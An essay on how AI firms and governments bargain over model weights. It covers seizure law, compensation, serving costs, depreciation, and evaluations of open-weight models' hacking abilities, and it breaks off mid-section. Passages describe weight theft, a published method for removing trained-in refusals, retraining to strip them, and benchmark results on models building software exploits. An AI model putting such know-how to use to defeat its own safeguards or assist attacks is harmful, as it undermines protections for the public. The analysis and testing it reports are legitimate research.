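# Model weights in bargaining between AI firms and governments: easy to copy, quick to lose value

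## What are model weights, and why do firms and governments bargain over them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and computer chips. A few firms, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make the most capable models, and governments want those models for work such as cyber operations and military planning. The firms want government contracts and need government goodwill, but they also want to keep others from obtaining their most valuable property and to limit how it is used, so the two sides bargain. The bargaining is unusual because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, yet the weights lose value within months as better models come out.

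### Training, running and holding a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers, until the model does what they want, such as following instructions, writing working code and refusing certain requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs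 hundreds of millions of dollars.

An AI developer's investment in a model produces a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND described weights as the crown jewels of a developer's work, because whoever takes them benefits from the investment in data, algorithms and computing power without repeating it.

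Running a trained model on a new request, called inference, does not change the weights. Inference takes far less hardware than training, but it still requires specialised chips, and models that generate long chains of reasoning before answering need more of them.

Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the firm's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back. The firm can log the requests, put filters around the model, replace it with a newer version or close the account. It loses these controls over a customer who holds the weights. That customer can run the model on its own machines, where the firm can't see how it is used, retrain it to remove behaviour it dislikes, and keep using it if the relationship ends.

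To possess a model in this sense, a user needs slightly more than the numbers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the network can process), a full account of the network's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes all of these for anyone to download, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A government in a dispute with a supplier can fall back on open-weight models. They are a fairly good fallback because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the advanced ones tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months.

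A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* compares a model with others at the time of its development, which suits a study of security. In a bargain that lasts for years, the comparison has to be updated. A frontier model in January may no longer be one by the summer, even though its weights have not changed.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

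The best-known theory of how foreign firms and governments bargain is the obsolescing bargain, which the American economist Raymond Vernon set out in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Drawing on mining and oil investments, Vernon argued that a foreign investor's bargaining power falls once its investment is sunk in the host country.

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how bargaining power shifts from a firm to a state after the firm invests. Before investing, the firm has capital and skills that the state lacks and can take them to another country, so the state offers generous terms. Once the firm has spent its money, the state can use what the firm has built as leverage against it. Meanwhile, local businesses learn the trade. If the project turns out more profitable than expected and the profits flow abroad, the original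 terms start to look like a mistake to the state. It then asks for more, perhaps higher taxes at first and, in the extreme case, the whole asset.

Chilean copper followed this course closely. A mining company can walk away before it digs, but by the 1960s the American company Anaconda had long since dug its mines in Chile, including Chuquicamata, the largest open-pit copper mine in the world. Edwards (2025) describes in *Expropriation Without Compensation* how the terms then tightened. Anaconda declined to sell when the Chilean government began buying into the large mines in 1966 and 1967. The copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and that year Anaconda gave in and sold the state 51 per cent of Chuquicamata and of a second mine at book value, with payment in bonds. Under a new tax regime, Chile would also take 91 per cent of anything copper sold for above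 60 cents a pound.

In July 1971 Salvador Allende's government nationalised the rest by constitutional amendment. It set compensation at book value minus "excessive profits". It defined these as each year's profit since 1955 above 12 per cent of book value, and calculated that it owed Anaconda nothing.

Allende was a Marxist who had campaigned on nationalisation, and Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, count Chile among the cases in which a change of regime was the main cause. Ideology surely explains the refusal to pay, but it explains less of the rest. Allende's Christian Democratic predecessor had made the purchases of 1967 and 1969, and Congress passed the amendment unanimously, with conservative votes. Many other countries also took over foreign firms. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms that governments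 in 76 developing countries forced out of their holdings between 1960 and 1976.

### Why weights fit the pattern badly

*Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) explains why mines and wells are close to ideal targets for expropriation. The owner sinks most of the cost at the start, the resource cannot move, and most developing countries can master the technology needed to keep a working mine running. The product is also uniform, so copper from a seized mine sells at about the price the old owner would have got.

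Weights share some of these features. The firm has already spent hundreds of millions by the time the file exists, and a state with enough chips and competent engineers can run a model that it could never have trained. Weights are easier to take, because they can be copied over a network.

But a mine has one operator at a time, so when Chile took Chuquicamata, Anaconda lost its business there. A government that takes a copy of a model leaves the firm with its own copy, its paying customers and its research staff, so the firm can keep operating. The firm does lose exclusivity and its say over how the government uses the model. That loss may matter a great deal to the firm, and if the government's copy leaks to a competitor, the commercial damage could be severe.

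A copy of the weights also loses value quickly. Edwards notes that Chuquicamata is still the largest open-pit copper mine in the world, more than fifty years after Chile seized it. By contrast, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines the American government forcing a firm to provide an existing model on the government's terms. Within a quarter, that model is no longer at the frontier, and within a year it risks falling behind what capable hobbyists can run at home, leaving the government with "a depreciating asset". The scenario's specifics are invented, so the dates are an insider's guess, but they agree roughly with the gap of several months between open-weight and proprietary models.

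A firm has some protection when its asset loses value unless the firm keeps renewing it, as students of Vernon's theory noticed long before AI. His thesis held up well in mining and oil but poorly in manufacturing, especially high technology. Eden and colleagues explain that a firm able to supply a stream of new investment and technology keeps the host dependent on it, so its bargaining power need not fade. They cite a study of nationalisations in India between 1973 and 1985, which found that technology-intensive firms were better able to keep their terms over the long run. Thomas and Worrall report that chemical and petrochemical firms created this dependence on purpose by splitting their projects into stages, which was somewhat less efficient but gave them something new to offer whenever the host government pressed them. An AI firm creates the same dependence in its ordinary business, since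 it is always working on the next model.

The comparison with manufacturers is imperfect. A seized factory may run badly without the parent company's parts, designs and managers, but a seized model runs exactly as well as it did on the firm's own servers, provided the government has the hardware and the people. A government can therefore take a firm's current model whole unusually easily, though the models the firm would build later are unusually hard to take.

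The model already supplied should therefore be distinguished from the firm's successor models, meaning later models that it has not yet handed over or has not yet built. Once the government has the supplied model's file, the firm has little about that model left to withhold. But having that file does not give the government the successors, because making them depends on the firm's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a firm can isolate as a discrete digital object, with this know-how, which is spread across researchers' code, documents, conversations and memories. The know-how matters a great deal, since the paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

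The separation between weights and know-how is imperfect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so whoever seizes a model also learns something about building the next one. And jhallard, who argues that a state cannot seize tacit knowledge, concedes that the argument weakens as firms automate their own research and depend on fewer people. But a government that wants to stay at the frontier needs successor models, and a firm that has handed over its current model can still bargain with those. In economists' formal models of the same trade-off for factories, a government leaves an investment alone only while it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from seizing the investment now.

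### How a state comes to hold weights, and which state it is

Weights reach a government by delivery under contract, by compulsion or by theft.

Under a contract, the firm installs a copy of the weights on government-controlled machines for a fee, usually with conditions on use. A contract can also provide only API access, which leaves the government without a copy. Compulsion means the state uses its legal powers to make the firm hand over the weights. Those powers may be old, like the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering American industry. The Pentagon threatened to invoke it in its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic over terms of service. Theft, or exfiltration, means copying weights out of a firm's systems without its permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting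 that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Which of these a government can use, and what it risks by doing so, depends on its position relative to the firm.

Vernon wrote about foreign investors, but an AI firm is often bargaining with its home government. A mining company could take its capital to another country before it dug, whereas an AI firm cannot easily leave the country where its staff, offices and much of its computing power already are. Because the home state's law reaches all of these, the government can try to make the firm train successor models as well as hand over existing ones. The successors might not be good, though, because the government cannot order the firm's researchers to stay or to try hard.

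A foreign state that buys access has a weaker bargaining position, at least at first. If it reaches the model only through the firm's servers abroad, the firm or the firm's own government can cut it off. Its position improves if the firm places the weights in a data centre on its territory, because it then becomes a host state, meaning one whose law governs the firm or the place where the weights are kept. The Gulf monarchies are candidates. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how cheap energy and accommodating rules draw AI data centres to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and firms keep their data and systems under their own national law wherever the data centre is. The host would be promising to leave the weights alone,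 but the data centre is expensive and cannot be moved, and on Vernon's reasoning promises about such assets come under strain once they are built.

Some states are refused access altogether by the firm or its home government. They have no contract to enforce and no jurisdiction over the firm. They can download open-weight models, as anyone can. They can also try distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, without needing the stronger model's weights. Or they can steal the weights. Theft wouldn't put future deliveries at risk, because the firm was never going to make any.

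## What does a government get when it takes a copy, and what would it owe?

A government that takes a copy of a frontier model's weights gets everything the model can do that day, in a file that fits on a handheld drive, but not the chips to run it, the software that makes it run well, or any later improvements. In the United States, the government would probably need Congress's permission to seize the weights outright. It might also owe the firm money, though perhaps much less than the firm thought it had lost.

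### The size of the file and the cost of making it

Firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their models, but some open-weight developers do. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the firm's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes. A ten-gigabit network link, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer that much data in about 20 minutes. A closed model could be several times larger and still fit on a few drives.

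Training a model costs far more than copying it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI up to July 2026. They put the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. A round figure of $500 million, spread over 2.8 terabytes, comes to about $180 per megabyte, while copying a megabyte costs practically nothing.

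Even $500 million leaves out most of the development work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that went on the final training runs for the models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs also took a small share at two Chinese firms, about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai.

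A government starting from nothing would therefore have to spend much more than one training run costs to reach the same point. It could save money if it already knew which ideas worked. Denain and Wu point out that a follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, although three firms are too few to show whether that happens in practice.

Spending has grown quickly since 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not the cost of making a model.

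### What comes with the weights

A copy runs as well as the original, so a government that holds one can do without the supplier. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that such a government no longer depends on the supplier staying solvent or on security clearances for the supplier's staff. Grogan was arguing for open-weight models, but the point holds for any weights a government has on its own machines.

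The government's copy might do more than the version paying customers use, because the weights do not include the filters that a firm puts around its model. Some of these filters pass risky requests to a weaker model. When Moonshot tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of long programming tasks, this happened on 35 per cent of the tasks, and Moonshot says it may have lowered Fable's score.

A government that takes the weights also gets the refusals the firm trained into the model. In jhallard's fictional scenario, the government gets the firm's latest model without the contract terms it disliked, but the model refuses to help with what looks like an automated system for choosing and attacking targets. It also refuses to sort intercepted English-language emails, because they might be part of domestic surveillance. The government asks for the same model without the refusals. The firm answers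 that it has no such product, and that nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence.

A government with the weights could try to remove the model's refusals without the firm's help. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple method that switched off refusals in 13 open-weight chat models with little effect on their other abilities. Those models were far smaller than today's frontier models, and a firm might find ways to make refusals harder to remove.

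Retraining a very large model is practical too. LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running and training models, had tools ready on the day the K3 weights came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour training run that raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 43 to 77 per cent. Removing refusals is a different task from teaching mathematics, but the same kind of software can do both. Trained-in refusals would probably delay a technically capable government but not stop it.

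### What the government has to supply itself

One copy of K3 can run on as few as eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the deployment guide for a widely used open-source program for serving models. Before the release, the guide's developers estimated that the model would need about 1,680 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so the guide's setup for those chips uses two servers, or sixteen chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, because a large group of closely linked chips runs the model more efficiently.

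Any moderately rich state could get 64 chips, but serving a whole army or intelligence service would take many more. vLLM advises using several servers for real production traffic, and AI agents that work for hours on a single task use far more computing power than people typing questions. The industry now builds data centres on the scale of one gigawatt, and Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one at $38 billion, though no government would need a whole one to run a single copied model.

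The serving software is a bigger obstacle than it may seem. K3's design differs from that of earlier models in several ways, so the LMSYS engineers, working with Moonshot and Nvidia, had to rebuild much of their program. Their first working version produced 44 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a single user. A long series of improvements raised that to about 113, and adding a small helper model, which predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check, raised it to about 423.

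Mistakes in such software can be hard to see. In one early version, a slightly wrong formula made the model's internal state drift from its correct values, but every answer still looked correct. A government running a proprietary model without its makers' help would have to find faults like that on its own. It could make the job easier by also taking the firm's serving code, which is just as easy to copy as the weights.

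The government would also want the developer's instructions for running the model. Moonshot AI, for example, warns that K3 can become highly unstable if the program around it fails to pass back the model's earlier reasoning. A firm has little reason to provide such guidance to a government that has just taken its model.

The copy stops improving when the government takes it. The model has no information about events after its training data end, and the firm does not send fixes when users find faults. The firm keeps learning from how its customers use the model, which jhallard describes as a source of training data for the next one. The file also lacks the know-how of the firm's staff, except what an expert can infer from it.

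None of this would stop the American government for long, since it can buy or rent chips and hire engineers.

### Which powers could compel delivery

American law gives the government several ways to pressure an AI firm, but none that clearly lets it take the weights. The best known is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Pentagon officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Title I of the Act lets the president move a defence order to the front of a company's queue, and require a company to accept such an order if he finds that the company can fill it. The government pays for what it orders, so this is a forced sale. The power lapses unless Congress renews the Act, which it has done many times.

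Whether Title I covers AI models is debatable. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side.

If the Pentagon wanted the same service other customers buy, only sooner, Title I would fit well. A demand for that service without the firm's usage rules would be harder to justify. The government can argue that a power to compel acceptance means little if the supplier may attach any conditions it likes. The firm can reply that its rules are part of what it sells. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act give the firm some support, because they let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.

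A demand for the weights goes further, because AI firms mostly sell their models' answers and keep the weights. The same regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. They also exempt things that a company makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. A firm that has already installed its weights on government machines under contract would find it harder to rely on these exceptions. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its regulations, and the courts would then have to decide what the Act allows.

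The government would have the most trouble ordering a firm to retrain a model, because it would be demanding a product that does not yet exist. jhallard, who is not a lawyer, notes that the government's power to compel new products is unclear even for well-defined goods such as ventilators and masks.

The Act's original Title II went beyond forced sales and let the president requisition property needed for defence, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that a president could not now seize an AI firm without Congress.

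The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. A president who seized weights today would face a further difficulty, because Congress once granted a general requisition power and then let it lapse.

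Some doubt remains because other statutes are still in force. A section of the Selective Service Act, the law behind the military draft, lets the president order supplies for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. It applies to articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose AI model fits that description poorly, but an administration with few other options might try it. Another statute lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. It does not cover trade secrets, and it would not make a firm hand over a file.

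The president has much more freedom to stop a firm from doing things. Redwood Research argues that he could use export controls and emergency economic powers to keep a firm's chips, money and weights in the country without going to Congress. Such powers can be disruptive. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The threat of such an order might persuade a firm to hand over its weights, but it does not give the government a right to them.

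jhallard assumes that a government will change the law if it wants a model badly enough. That may well be true. But the model loses value while Congress debates, so even a short delay costs the government something.

### Whether copying counts as a taking

If Congress did authorise a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would still bar the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the clause otherwise puts no limit on what the government can seize, which may be land, patents, copyrights or company shares. When the government copies a model's weights, the firm still has its model, so it is hard to decide whether the government has taken anything at all.

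The closest Supreme Court case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides to get approval to sell them. The law let the agency publish some of the data and consult the data when it considered other companies' products. Monsanto still had its data, much as an AI firm would still have its weights after the government copied them.

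The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, and that the right to exclude others is central to that property. Once others may use a secret, its owner loses the competitive advantage that made it valuable. It did not matter that the data were still useful to Monsanto.

This reasoning suits weights well, since firms guard them closely and profit because competitors lack them. But Monsanto won only part of its case. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out how the agency would use applicants' data. A company that applied anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, and the government owed it nothing under the Fifth Amendment.

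A government could try to exploit the second half of that ruling by requiring firms to deposit their weights before selling a frontier model, then arguing that any firm on the market had agreed to the deal. How well this would work may depend on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government owed growers compensation for raisins it made them set aside to support the price. The government relied on *Monsanto*, but the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which growers had given up their rights. Raisins, wrote Chief Justice Roberts, "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can break into computer networks looks much more like the pesticide, so the government might have a stronger argument than it had in *Horne*.

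A government could also argue that copying is not a taking because it leaves the owner with so much. The Texas Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021). The university had used a photographer's aerial picture of Houston on its website without paying. The court held that this was not automatically a taking, because the photographer could still use the picture and license it to others.

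That case concerned copyright, which survives copying, whereas a trade secret is lost once it is published. But if a government ran the weights on a closed network and showed them to nobody, the firm's secret would survive too. The agency in *Monsanto* was using one company's data to help approve its competitors' products, whereas an AI firm in this position would keep its whole lead over other AI firms. A court following *Monsanto* could still find a taking, because the firm would have lost its right to exclude the government, but the loss to be compensated would be smaller.

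### What the government would pay

American courts base compensation on what the owner lost, usually measured by the market value on the day of the taking. They ignore what the taker gained, so the government would owe no more for a copied model if it helped to win a war.

*Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is the usual guide to property taken for a limited time. In 1942 the army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and ran it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could claim for lasting damage to its customer routes as well as a fair rent for the plant. The army had shut the company out of its business for years without buying it out, so the company could not simply start again elsewhere.

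As with the laundry, the government's use of a copied model eventually ends, because sooner or later a better model makes the copy hardly worth running. A rent, or licence fee, over the model's useful life is therefore a sensible measure of what the government owes. The AI firm would have little claim for lost customers, since it can go on serving everyone else. But it loses exclusivity, so it can no longer charge the government for access or withhold it.

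The firm may mind losing the power to refuse more than anything else, but a court probably would not award compensation for that loss. The Court said in *Kimball* that compensation covers value that one owner could transfer to another, but not value peculiar to the present owner. Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would therefore increase the compensation only to the extent that a licence without those restrictions sells for more.

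Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestricted licence for a new model would cost $20 million in its first month, and that the price drops by a tenth every month as better models appear. The monthly payments of $20 million, $18 million, $16.2 million and so on add up to $20 million ÷ 0.1, or $200 million, with about $144 million of that due in the first year. If the government waits six months before taking the copy, the first payment falls to $10.6 million and the total to $106 million.

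The date of the taking therefore matters far more than it would for a piece of land. Once the date is fixed, a later fall in the price does not reduce what the firm is owed, and interest makes up for slow payment. But if a government spends six months threatening the firm before it acts, it will pay about half what it would have paid at the start, and the model will also be worth less to the government.

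The two sides would probably disagree widely about the opening price, because firms hardly ever sell unrestricted copies of their best models. The firm could base its claim on its costs. Using the OpenAI figures, it might claim $500 million if it counted only final training runs, and up to $5 billion if it counted all the research. But courts generally prefer evidence of market value to evidence of cost, and the firm has already spent the money whether or not the government takes a copy.

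The government could argue that, since anyone can download K3, a buyer would pay only for what the firm's model can do beyond K3. Moonshot AI admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but in its tests the three are close on many tasks. On this view, the right price is modest from the start and approaches zero as open-weight models catch up. The argument is strong for ordinary office work but weaker for tasks such as cyber operations, where a small advantage may be worth a great deal to a buyer.

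A firm's losses could also far exceed any licence fee. Porcaro considers a government takeover of a whole company, starting with a firm whose 100 million shares trade at $2, which the government could seize for $200 million. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, although Porcaro thinks the government might be able to take control at a steep discount.

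Most of that $1.4 trillion must depend on models that Anthropic has yet to build. If the seizure of one copy led investors to value the company 1 per cent lower, shareholders would lose $14 billion, seventy times the $200 million in the example above. Courts do not usually compensate owners for such knock-on losses. The firm would also struggle to get compensation from the government if a thief stole the government's copy and it reached a competitor.

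When the firm can go to court also depends on whether Congress has authorised the seizure. The Court held in *Monsanto* that a company cannot block an authorised taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. An AI firm in that position might win compensation years after its model had become obsolete. The steel companies, by contrast, got their mills back as soon as the Court ruled, because Truman had seized them without authority.

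## How fast do model weights lose their value?

Model weights lose their advantage over other models with time, though a stored copy will work as well in ten years as it does today. In 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models that were about three to ten months old, depending on the task and who did the measuring.

### Absolute ability and relative value

A model's absolute ability is what it can do, and its relative value is what a user gains by having it instead of the best alternative. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that a model from 2024 still responds to requests as it did when new. Any loss of value therefore comes from better or cheaper models.

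Zhang and colleagues measured that loss on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major firm and can switch between them by changing a few characters of code. They tracked each model's share of spending there from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical model that launched at the frontier lost half its share within about twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Rival firms' newer models took about four fifths of the share it lost.

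How quickly model weights lost value depended on what the model was used for. A frontier model's share of the tokens used for programming halved in nine weeks. Its share for role-play took seven months to halve, and its share for translation did not fall. Older models probably translate well enough for most buyers, while programmers keep finding harder jobs for better models.

How quickly a model loses its value also depends on how a government uses it. jhallard observes that defence agencies often care more about reliability than about having the latest model, but that small advantages add up quickly in cyberwarfare and scenario planning. An army can keep using an old model to summarise reports as long as it does the job well enough, whatever models its rivals have. But an older model may be less useful for breaking into foreign networks, because the defenders may have newer models that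 find and fix the same flaws first.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to repair their systems before everyone else gets the same abilities.

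A copied model can lose its relative value even for tasks where its absolute ability is still enough. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses. A seized model may still translate well in 2030, but it gives its holder no advantage if a free model translates just as well.

### How far free models trail the frontier

A government's substitute is the best model it could use without the firm's consent, and its lag is how many months that substitute trails the frontier. Since anyone can download an open-weight model, the open-weight lag is the longest that a government with enough chips has to accept. A government that can also buy from a rival firm has a shorter lag. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely cover the same models.

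To measure a lag, evaluators usually look for the first closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model, and count the months between the two releases. The answer depends heavily on the tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the best open-weight model at the time, and several evaluators measured it:

- On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*
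- On short cyber tasks, UK AISI found it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also found it level with Opus 4.6 on cyber. Across all subjects it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains.

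Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model well below even Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

The choice between public and private tests made an even larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which CAISI (2026) evaluated in April. DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight months.

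CAISI's method comes from educational testing, which has to compare students who have sat different exams. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI picks the scores that best fit all the results, then checks when the leading American models reached the same θ. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

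CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which reduces the risk that it chose unflattering ones because its government is competing with China. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern among open models in general, which were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, and the questions can leak into training data by accident. A government's own problems are unlikely to be on a public test, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to what it would experience.

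Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI's figures also show the frontier rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The same index can therefore give quite different estimates of the lag.

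It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the later figure of four months, and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

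### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much the lag can vary for a single model. Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after its release on 16 July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quoted an American analyst whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

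A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found it far behind the most capable closed American models.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, such as crashing the program or reading and writing its memory. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

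K3 did not reach that stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3 earned 32 per cent of the available credit, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, so it could often do the early part of the work. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had earned 57 per cent. K3's score was more than half of that, but the comparison overstates K3's value to an intelligence agency that needs to take over a machine, because the agency has little use for an unfinished attack.

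The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times.

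The results are preliminary. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. This is the right comparison for a study of seized weights, because a government with the weights would not have those safeguards either. They also warn that K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so even the closed models' success rates are weak evidence of how they would perform against well-guarded targets.

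These results are hard to convert into a lag in months because K3 had not yet caught up with the models it trailed. CAISI had measured GPT-5.5, released in April, at 41 per cent on ExploitBench. If that score is comparable with K3's 32 per cent, K3 was at least three months behind on this kind of work, though it appeared to be weeks behind in general.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason. Closed models block many hacking requests, so a developer who trained a model on their answers would have fewer good examples of hacking than of, say, mathematics.

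The gap soon narrowed. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find and exploit security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) overstated the model's ability if Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months is right. But in October Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. This shows that a freely available model could produce serious browser attacks within months of K3's failure. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would have passed the test K3 failed, because the browser was different and the starting point was easier in some respects.

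### Prices, rankings and retirement

A copied model also loses value as its abilities become cheaper to buy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed test score, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost is the number of tokens a model used on the test multiplied by the lowest available price per token. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, so a result that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later.

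Other estimates vary widely:

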